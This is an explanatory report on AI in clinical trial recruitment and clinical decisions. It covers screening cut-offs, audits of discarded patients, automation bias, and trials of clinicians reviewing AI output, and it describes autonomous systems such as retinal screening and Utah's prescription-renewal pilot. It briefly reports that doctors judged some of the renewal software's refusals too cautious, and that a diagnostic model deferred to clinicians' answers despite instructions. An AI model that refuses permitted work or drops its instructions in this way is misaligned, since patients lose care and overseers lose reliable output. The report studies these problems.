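The balance between missed patients and wrong flags depends on the score below which software discards a patient. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) tested a commercial scoring program called Jev on 6,975 pairs of synthetic patients and trials. Jev ranked the pairs well, scoring an eligible pair above an ineligible one about 88% of the time. But at its standard cut-off of 0.5, it labelled only 23.7% of pairs eligible, when the true share was 56.5%.

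Those figures, combined with Jev's accuracy of 63.9%, imply that Jev discarded about 2,400 of the 3,939 eligible pairs, or six in ten, and that about 93% of the pairs it flagged were correct. Staff who reviewed the flagged pairs would have found few errors and would not have seen the eligible pairs that Jev had discarded. Adjusting the decision rule on a separate set of patients raised accuracy to 81.3% without changing the program itself.

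Ibrahim and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off to meet a preset sensitivity target, then measuring on new patients the share of eligible trials it keeps, the length of the list and the work it creates. They add that a low score alone should never exclude a patient from clinical review. A site that takes this advice literally can use the software only to decide which charts staff read first, not as a filter.

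A sensitivity target also requires a reliable list of who was eligible. Ni and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 100%, but they had fixed it at that level. They calculated how many names an oncologist would have to read to find everyone who had enrolled in each trial, and the average fell from 163 to 24. An eligible patient whom the doctors had overlooked at the time could not count as missed, because the calculation included only patients who had enrolled.

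In a live trial, the oncologist doesn't know in advance how far down the list to read. Ni's team also had an oncologist check shorter lists for ten of the trials, each with twice as many names as the trial had enrolled patients. These lists contained only 29 of the 38 enrolled patients, along with five eligible patients who had not enrolled.

### Auditing the discarded patients

CT:IQ's *Using Artificial Intelligence in clinical trial recruitment* (2025), a guide for Australian trial sites, suggests reviewing the list of patients the AI excluded. In the guide's worked example, that list has 8,676 names and would take almost 2,900 hours to read, so the hospital group would have to review only a sample.

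Suppose staff check 300 discarded charts at random, which takes 100 hours, and find no eligible patients. If the true share of eligible patients among those discarded is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ charts is roughly $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the rule of three:

$$p_{\text{max}} \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

The hospital group can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the discarded patients were eligible. Of 8,676 discarded patients, 1% is 87 people. If the filter flagged 364 eligible patients and discarded 87, its sensitivity would be only 81%. The 1% is a share of all discarded patients, most of whom were never eligible, so it can be low even when the filter loses a sizable share of the eligible patients.

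In the example, the filter has discarded 36 eligible patients, and a random sample of 300 discarded charts would include none of them about 28% of the time. To lower the upper limit on missed eligible patients to 36, staff would need to review about 720 discarded charts and find no eligible patients.

The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every eligible patient. If the auditor found only 36.4% of them, as the screener in San Antonio did, up to about 240 patients could still have been missed after the same clean sample of 300.

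*Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, a literature review, reports a real audit of this kind, though it checked research papers rather than patients. AI-assisted screening had excluded 339 papers, and the review's two authors rechecked a random 100. They found that two had been wrongly excluded, a rate of 2% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). This suggests that about seven of the 339 papers were wrongly excluded, and possibly as many as 24.

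The authors rejected one of those two papers again during the recheck and recognised the mistake only when they looked at it once more. They also counted a third paper as missed at first, but later decided that excluding it had been right. An audit of patients would need the same second look, preferably by someone who doesn't know the software's result.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find missed patients. Reading the charts just below the cut-off would have found both patients whom the San Antonio filter missed. But it would not find Anna if the software treated the copied note of a "recent heart attack" as accurate and gave her a very low score. A site needs to read extra charts near the cut-off to recover patients, and to check a random sample of all discarded charts to estimate how many missed patients remain.

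### Who is more likely to be missed

Patients whose care is spread across several hospitals are at particular risk. If another hospital treated Anna's heart attack, her own clinic may never have received the discharge letter that gives its date. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* describes a study of AI matching for cancer trials in which missing structured data accounted for 28% of errors. These errors were often missed patients whose records implied, but did not state, that they met a criterion.

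The outcome depends on how the software treats missing information. A strict rule counts an undocumented criterion as failed, while a lenient one keeps the patient under consideration and leaves staff with more charts to check. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* calls this choice a value judgement. It warns that a strict rule disadvantages people with sparse records, and that how much doctors document varies with continuity of care, language, insurance and hospital resources. The paper did not measure this effect because its patients were synthetic.

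Models miss fewer eligible patients when unclear records are read leniently, but they do not find them all. Claessens and colleagues counted missing or contradictory information in the patient's favour, and their three language models still missed 8% to 17% of eligible patient-trial pairs. The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on longer criteria.

An overall sensitivity can conceal a large gap between groups. Suppose 100 of the 400 eligible patients in the example have fragmented records, and the filter finds 79% of them but 95% of the other 300. It misses 21 patients with fragmented records and 15 of the others. The total is still 36 and the overall sensitivity is still 0.91, but patients with fragmented records make up a quarter of those eligible and more than half of those missed. Fewer than a fifth of the studies that Yin and colleagues reviewed addressed bias.

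MAPS-LLM found no significant difference in race, gender or ethnicity between the people enrolled by the two methods. This does not show whether those enrolled resemble everyone who was eligible, because the two groups would also look alike if staff and software tended to miss the same people.

Blood also reports the share of patients found eligible in each group, and more people were found eligible than enrolled. Among Hispanic patients, the share was 9.4% with manual screening and 18.3% with AI. Among Black patients, it was 14.3% and 17.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both shares were higher with AI, so there is no sign that the software disadvantaged these patients.

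The trial was too small to rule out lower sensitivity for Hispanic patients. The AI-assisted group included 123 Hispanic patients, and 18.3% of them is at most 22 or 23 people. If RECTIFIER's sensitivity for these patients had been 70% instead of 90%, it would have found about five fewer, a difference the trial could not have detected. The study also included only patients who had visited the hospital group and had their heart function measured within the past two years, so people who received their care elsewhere were not part of the comparison.

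An audit of discarded patients has the same difficulty with small groups unless it samples each group separately. If a quarter of the discarded patients in the example have fragmented records, a random sample of 300 includes only about 75 of them. Even if none of those 75 is eligible, the rate in that group could be as high as 4%, which again means up to 87 missed people, this time among about 2,180. If staff drew all 300 charts from that group and found no eligible patient, the upper limit would fall to about 22 people. For a very small group, they could read every discarded chart.

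Even then, the auditor may be reading the same incomplete record as the software. CT:IQ advises sites to understand how far records from different health services can be combined. For at least some of the sampled patients, staff would have to request the missing records or, if they have permission to make contact, ask the patient. In Anna's case, either step could show that her heart attack was eight months ago.

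## Do reviewers notice when the model is wrong?

Opening a chart helps only if the reviewer recognises a wrong answer. Reviewers can fail by over-reliance (accepting a wrong output) or under-reliance (rejecting a right one). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. The coordinator relies on the software too much if she accepts its exclusion of Anna for a "recent heart attack" without looking for the discharge letter. She relies on it too little if it correctly dates the heart attack to eight months ago but she believes last month's note instead. Anna loses her chance to join the trial in both cases.

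### The error left after review

Suppose a model is wrong in a share $p$ of cases. A reviewer checks every answer, corrects a share $d$ of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns a share $w$ of the correct ones. The error rate after review is

$$E = p(1-d) + (1-p)w$$

where $p(1-d)$ is the model's errors that the reviewer leaves in place and $(1-p)w$ is the new errors that the reviewer adds.

| Model's error rate ($p$) | Errors corrected ($d$) | Correct answers overturned ($w$) | Error after review |
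|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 3% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 6% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 9.7% |
| 2% | 50% | 3% | 3.9% |

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors. If she also overturns 3% of its correct answers, the error rate falls to 7.7%. If she overturns 6%, it rises to 10.4%, which is worse than the model alone. This small difference matters because the model gives nine correct answers for every wrong one.

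Review reduces error only while $w$ is below $pd/(1-p)$. That limit is 5.6% for the model with a 10% error rate, but only 1.0% for one with a 2% error rate. So the reviewer who helped the weaker model almost doubles the errors of the stronger one, even when working just as carefully. At the other extreme, a reviewer who never changes anything provides nominal oversight, meaning human review that is formally in place but has little chance of changing the outcome.

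Review helps much more on a filter's list, where most of the names are wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 960 of the 1,324 flagged patients were ineligible, so $p$ was 73%. Staff corrected 98% of those wrong flags and mistakenly removed 5% of the eligible patients, which left an error rate of 2.8%. But the 98% was an assumption, and studies of how doctors respond to wrong answers have found much lower rates.

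### What recruitment staff followed and rejected

In Parikh's trial of assisted chart reading, the software made staff less accurate on ECOG performance status, a standard scale of how well a cancer patient manages daily life, from fully active to completely disabled. Staff accepted badly wrong answers, which Parikh attributes to automation bias.

On some criteria, which he doesn't name, staff with the software did worse than the AI alone. He attributes their rejection of right answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to what one already believes. The software helped with tumour staging and biomarkers, both of which Winship Cancer Institute describes as areas where manual review is especially prone to error.

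The difference between biomarkers and performance status is probably due to how easily staff can check an answer. A biomarker result is usually a line in a laboratory report, so a coordinator can compare it with the software's answer. The notes may contain only indirect evidence of performance status, so the coordinator may find no sentence that contradicts a wrong answer. If so, a coordinator could catch nearly every error on one criterion and very few on another, and a single value of $d$ for the whole tool would hide that.

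### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by planting errors in a model's output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

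Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% among doctors who saw the unaltered advice and 73.3% among those who saw the flawed version. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed version contained errors in half the cases, so if accuracy on the other half was unaffected, accuracy was about 28 points lower where the advice was wrong.

This trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without AI. It shows that doctors often failed to filter out errors, but not that they would have done better without the software. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, though it clearly wasn't enough.

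An experiment with mammograms also compared right advice with wrong advice, and radiologists were much less accurate when the advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

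| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The "AI" was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is more than most hospitals would tolerate, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists follow a real product's mistakes. But the run of correct answers at the start is realistic. A coordinator who finds a new tool right about her first ten patients has good reason to check the eleventh less closely.

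Evidence from live care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The researchers could tell those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without the chatbot little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's errors, and they may have paid it little attention.

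### Right answers that doctors reject

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of failure in the same doctors. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from a program called CORA, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

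The published counts are enough to work out how the doctors handled CORA's right and wrong answers.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

In the formula, $p$ was 12.5%, $d$ was 34% and $w$ was 10.4%. The error rate after review was 17.4%, well below the doctors' 29.2% without help but above CORA's 12.5% alone. The doctors got slightly more answers wrong by not taking CORA's correct advice (67) than by not correcting its errors (61).

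Automation bias explains only some of those 61 errors. In 44, the doctor had given a wrong answer before seeing CORA's, and nobody who started out wrong reached the right answer when CORA was wrong too. In the other 17, the doctor had the right answer and changed it after seeing CORA's. A more sceptical reviewer could have avoided those 17 errors but would have needed better knowledge of dermatology to avoid the 44.

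Physicians can also rely too little on stronger models. In Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*, 101 US physicians wrote management plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out the model's valuable suggestions and scored below many AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding those suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the AI did. When physicians used the chatbot, they averaged fewer than two exchanges with it.

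The gap was even wider in *RareLens* (2026), a study of a system for rare diseases. The system handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for physicians alone.

Results of this kind are common. Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the breast cancer study), cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, conducted a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies and found full complementarity less often than expected. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported more bluntly that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone, citing a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that is apparently the same one. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another meta-analysis, also found that teams did not consistently beat the model in studies that tested both.

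According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments inside and outside medicine found that people and models working together improved performance when the people were better than the model and worsened it when the model was better. Parikh's trial, in which the AI alone was less accurate than the staff, fits this pattern. RECTIFIER was more accurate than the Boston study staff in the test on past records, so staff who overruled it on individual patients might well have made the results worse, unless they had information it lacked, such as a letter missing from the record or a conversation with the patient.

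### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on software for a task may become worse at doing it themselves, which would make them less able to notice when the software is wrong. The most cited evidence for this is a 2025 study from Poland, in which endoscopists who had become used to AI assistance found precancerous growths less often in colonoscopies without it than they had before. The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting growths on a moving image is also a different skill from reading charts.

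None of the recruitment trials measured how well coordinators screened without help after months of using a tool. Their screening skills could plausibly decline, especially where they see only a filter's shortlist and rarely practise on a full record. In the table of invented figures above, a fall in $d$ from 50% to 30% raises the error rate from 7.7% to 9.7%, which removes almost all the benefit of review.

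### Judging before seeing the answer

The most obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared both orders with 70 US clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. The other answered first, pasted their answers into the system, and then read the AI's assessment and a comparison of it with their own.

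Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they gave their own answer first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering before seeing the AI's answer therefore didn't make clinicians more accurate. The trial included no planted errors, so it could not test whether answering first protects clinicians against following bad advice.

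The order also affected the model's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% when it went second, even though it was instructed to disregard the clinician's view. A model that has been given the coordinator's verdict is therefore a poor second reader, and a site that wants two independent judgements should record both before sharing either.

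That independence tends to disappear afterwards. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who worked in series with an AI were both right or both wrong with it in all but 6.1% to 14.6% of cases. Physicians who used the AI alongside their own reasoning agreed with it less and were no less accurate. Liu's meta-analysis likewise favoured considering human and AI judgments together over passing the case from one to the other.

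All the doctors in Chanda's study answered each question before seeing CORA's answer. They still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where it was right and CORA's was wrong. If they had seen CORA's answer at the start, nobody could have told those 17 reversals apart from questions they would have got wrong anyway.

At a recruitment site, a coordinator who judges every criterion before seeing the model's answer has to read the whole chart, so the tool saves her no time. She could judge first only for a sample of patients, or only on criteria where the tool is known to mislead people, such as performance status.

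### Source passages and warning lights

Most recruitment tools that show their answers to staff also show the passages behind them, on the assumption that staff will use the passages to check the answers. Chanda's results suggest that a passage can also persuade people to accept an answer. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, doctors adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34.0% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

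These last groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, the passages didn't protect the doctors in those 15 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, just as the note of Anna's "recent heart attack" mentions the right event but doesn't give its date.

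Chanda and colleagues propose testing displays that show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. For the heart attack criterion, a tool could require a dated source before it presents the exclusion as supported. But displaying sources can't help with what the model left out. In tests by Wu and colleagues, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors.

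How the model explains its answer also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists made 2,020 assessments of real cases with model output in different formats. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, reports that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning gives readers more places to notice a mistake. A recruitment tool could do the equivalent by showing "heart attack on this date, trial window six months, therefore not excluded" instead of "criterion not met".

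Showing reviewers the model's uncertainty has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

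The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one raised the scores. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to recognise than natural ones. If three models all read a copied "recent heart attack" as recent, the wrong answer would get a green light, and the coordinator would have even less reason to look for the discharge letter.

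### Seeded cases and limits on workload

A site can measure its own reviewers as these researchers did, by mixing cases with known wrong answers into the ordinary ones. The share of these seeded errors that staff correct estimates $d$. The site should also seed cases with correct answers to estimate $w$, because a reviewer could score perfectly on the errors by rejecting everything.

The planted-error trials show that seeding errors works as a measurement. They don't show that it makes reviewers more vigilant, because the participants in each trial did all their cases in one experiment, and no trial compared routine work with and without seeding. Precise estimates also require fairly large numbers of cases. If a coordinator catches ten of 20 seeded errors, the interval for her true catch rate runs from 27% to 73%. If she overturns nine of 300 correct answers, the interval for $w$ runs from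 about 1.4% to 5.6%. For a model with a 10% error rate, that interval covers nearly the whole range from a clear benefit to no benefit.

The seeded errors need to resemble real ones. A correct quotation from an outdated note tests whether the coordinator looks beyond what the tool shows her, whereas an impossible age only tests whether she is paying any attention. The site also has to remove seeded patients before anyone calls them.

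The case for limiting reviewers' workload rests more on common sense than on evidence. None of these experiments varied how many cases a reviewer had to handle, so they don't support any particular number of charts per hour. They do suggest that time alone isn't enough, since the doctors in the first Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed bad advice. A limit probably helps only if reviewers use the extra time to check the chart, as Parikh believes his staff did during their 37 minutes.

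Simply telling people to think harder has a poor record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a controlled trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of strategies for deliberately questioning one's first impression, failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

### Is a clinician in the loop a weak safeguard?

Some writers conclude from evidence like this that clinicians are a poor check on the model, or even make its results worse. Medical Economics and epocrates both report this argument. It rests partly on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override software's advice even when the software is known to be more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. These writers also argue that regular use may erode the skills clinicians need to supervise the model. In their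 best-known example, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76%.

The trial by Everett and colleagues gives a partial answer, because it used the same written cases and scoring as that earlier study. In the earlier study, physicians using ordinary GPT-4 scored almost no higher than those without it. Physicians in the Everett trial gained seven to ten points using a version designed to compare its reasoning with theirs, though the model alone did about as well in both studies. The later participants had more experience with AI (8% were first-time users, compared with 32%), which may account for part of the gain. Even with the redesigned version, physicians did no better than the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

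*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes a related objection to the pessimistic meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It re-examines all 74 studies behind that analysis and finds that most neglected features that help people learn. People can't learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right. Coordinators get some of this feedback from formal screening, but only about patients they put forward.

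Amoei and colleagues accept that review often fails and propose that hospitals measure the problem before adopting a model. Clinicians and the model judge the same cases independently, and the hospital counts how often only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong. Two equally accurate models can differ greatly in value if one fails on the cases clinicians also get wrong and the other gets those cases right.

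In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong 9.5% of the time and the model 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. Instead, both are wrong in 1.5%, or 2.1 times as many, so a second reader catches fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent. They suggest 1.2 times the independent rate as a possible upper limit for adopting a model. In Chanda's study, doctor and program were both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected under independence. That is 1.6 times as many, which is above the suggested limit.

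The proposal is untested and would be hard to apply. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most hospitals could not obtain 20,000 expert verdicts. The problem is worse in recruitment because only eligible patients can be missed, and at the 4% eligibility rate in the earlier example, 1,000 charts would include only 40 of them.

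The critics are right that having a human reviewer guarantees little, and checking every answer may do harm when the model is already better than its reviewers. But their evidence mostly concerns diagnosis from written cases, where doctor and model have the same information. A trial coordinator can get information the model lacks, for example by requesting a letter from another hospital or asking Anna when she had her heart attack. Review is most likely to be useful when the reviewer adds such facts, and least likely when she only reads the same note and says whether she agrees.

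## Where does clinical AI already act with little human intervention?

A reviewer who only rereads what the software has read may add little. Some clinical services no longer have a person check every case. Software screens for diabetic eye disease and reports some normal chest X-rays by itself, and Utah is testing automatic prescription renewals. A Swedish breast screening trial and a Google research project kept people involved in every case but gave software part of their work.

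### Photographs of the retina

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as the first diagnostic AI that works without a clinician interpreting the images. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, which can damage the retina before the patient notices anything wrong. An operator in a primary care office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the patient goes to an eye specialist, who makes the diagnosis. If not, the patient normally repeats the test in a year. If the photographs are too poor to grade, the operator retakes them, and if the new ones can't be graded either, the patient also goes to a specialist.

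The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images to provide the reference diagnoses. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), against a preset target of 85%. Its specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%, and it could grade 96.1% of patients.

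The software therefore misses about one in eight patients who have the disease. Since 23.8% of the trial's patients had it, about 4% of negative results would be wrong. The specialist soon discovers a false alarm, but a missed case is discovered only at the next test or when the patient's sight gets worse. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes this as a tradeoff of such systems, which handle more patients but lose the continual feedback that clinicians would give.

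Other systems have followed, including AEYE-DS. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of it, with more than 1,200 patients, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, though most of the researchers work for its maker. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most research on retinal AI measures accuracy, not what happens to patients. One randomised trial did measure uptake, and every young person with diabetes who was offered the autonomous test completed screening.

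According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink reports and signs off chest X-rays it classifies as normal, without a radiologist's review, and sends all others to the radiologist's worklist, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Sectra has bought ChestLink's developer, Oxipit. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* notes that the software is certified in Europe for autonomous use.

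Researchers tested ChestLink on past films from 1,529 patients in the Copenhagen region. Radiologists judged 429 of the films normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of these with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. That was 28% of the normal films but 7.8% of all films. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* reports that ChestLink correctly held back 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal films.

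The comparison in that headline makes the software look better than it is, because ChestLink also sent 309 normal films to a radiologist, and a reader who clears almost no films will miss few abnormal ones. The remaining 0.9% is about ten abnormal films. ChestLink would therefore have reported about 130 films by itself, about one in 13 of them abnormal. That proportion would probably be lower in an outpatient clinic, where fewer films show disease.

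Hospitals introduce autonomous reporting in stages. *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* describes an audit of the hospital's past films, then a supervised period, and only then reporting without a radiologist. Each day, the software lists the films it reported alone. Hardian Health, a consultancy whose clients include the software's maker, Oxipit, adds in *Clinician in the AI Loop* that a person regularly audits a sample. Without this audit, an error surfaces when a later scan or the patient's symptoms reveal it.

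Hardian argues that manufacturers use the clinician in the loop to pass their risk to users, and should instead gather enough evidence for clinicians to rely on the software's output. Hardian has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is right that a manufacturer promises less by offering only "decision support" than by letting its software sign a report.

### One reader or two in breast screening

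Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave the mammograms of about 53,000 women a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. An equally large control group had the usual double reading.

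Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported method reduced reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so the method found the extra cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support than in the control group, where it was 73.8%.

A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore used interval cancers as its main outcome. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives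 interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

The difference is about 11 women per group of 53,000. A rough calculation from the rates gives a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval about 0.65 to 1.19). The trial is therefore good evidence that the new method isn't meaningfully worse, but the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance.

The strongest evidence on low-intervention AI comes from MASAI, which tested the most cautious design. A radiologist read every mammogram and remained responsible for the decision, while the software determined only whether a second radiologist would also read it.

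### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has suspended some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic can test AI renewals. The service opened in January 2026, and a renewal costs $4. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine.
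2. The software checks a dispensing record for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness.
4. If her answers fit its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

The software is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. Its original list had 192 medicines, mostly common ones for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and no controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) defends the list by saying that it leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes that both need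 blood tests for safe use.

Under the agreement, doctors were to check the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later adopted stricter rules. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the state must approve the move to the next phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026.

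During the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a 97% rate, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In 31% of the cases where the software declined to renew, doctors considered the decision too cautious.

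Both percentages are based on information the software itself had gathered. A doctor who sees only the patient's answers can't notice a kidney test that neither the patient nor the software mentioned. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In its memorandum, the state accepts that a full record would allow a better-informed decision, but it recommends encouraging access to records instead of requiring it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

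The test has been small. State figures that journalists later obtained show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. If those were all the prescriptions filled, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number reviewed, so the rate of such disagreements can't be calculated. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

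The state has removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for heart rhythm) and butalbital (for headache). The memorandum also proposed asking patients about bleeding before any renewal of certain blood thinners and having a doctor take over if they report a warning sign. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state allowed another company's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, although doctors must review every case.

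The Utah Medical Board (2026) called for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill in the first phase. This reply addresses the objection for the first phase but not for the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

A licensed doctor's name appears on each renewal, and the company must insure itself against malpractice claims or cover them from its own funds. But under the agreement, the state promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber.

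### An AI interview with a doctor's approval

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give individual advice. A primary care doctor then reviews the case and authorises any diagnosis or treatment.

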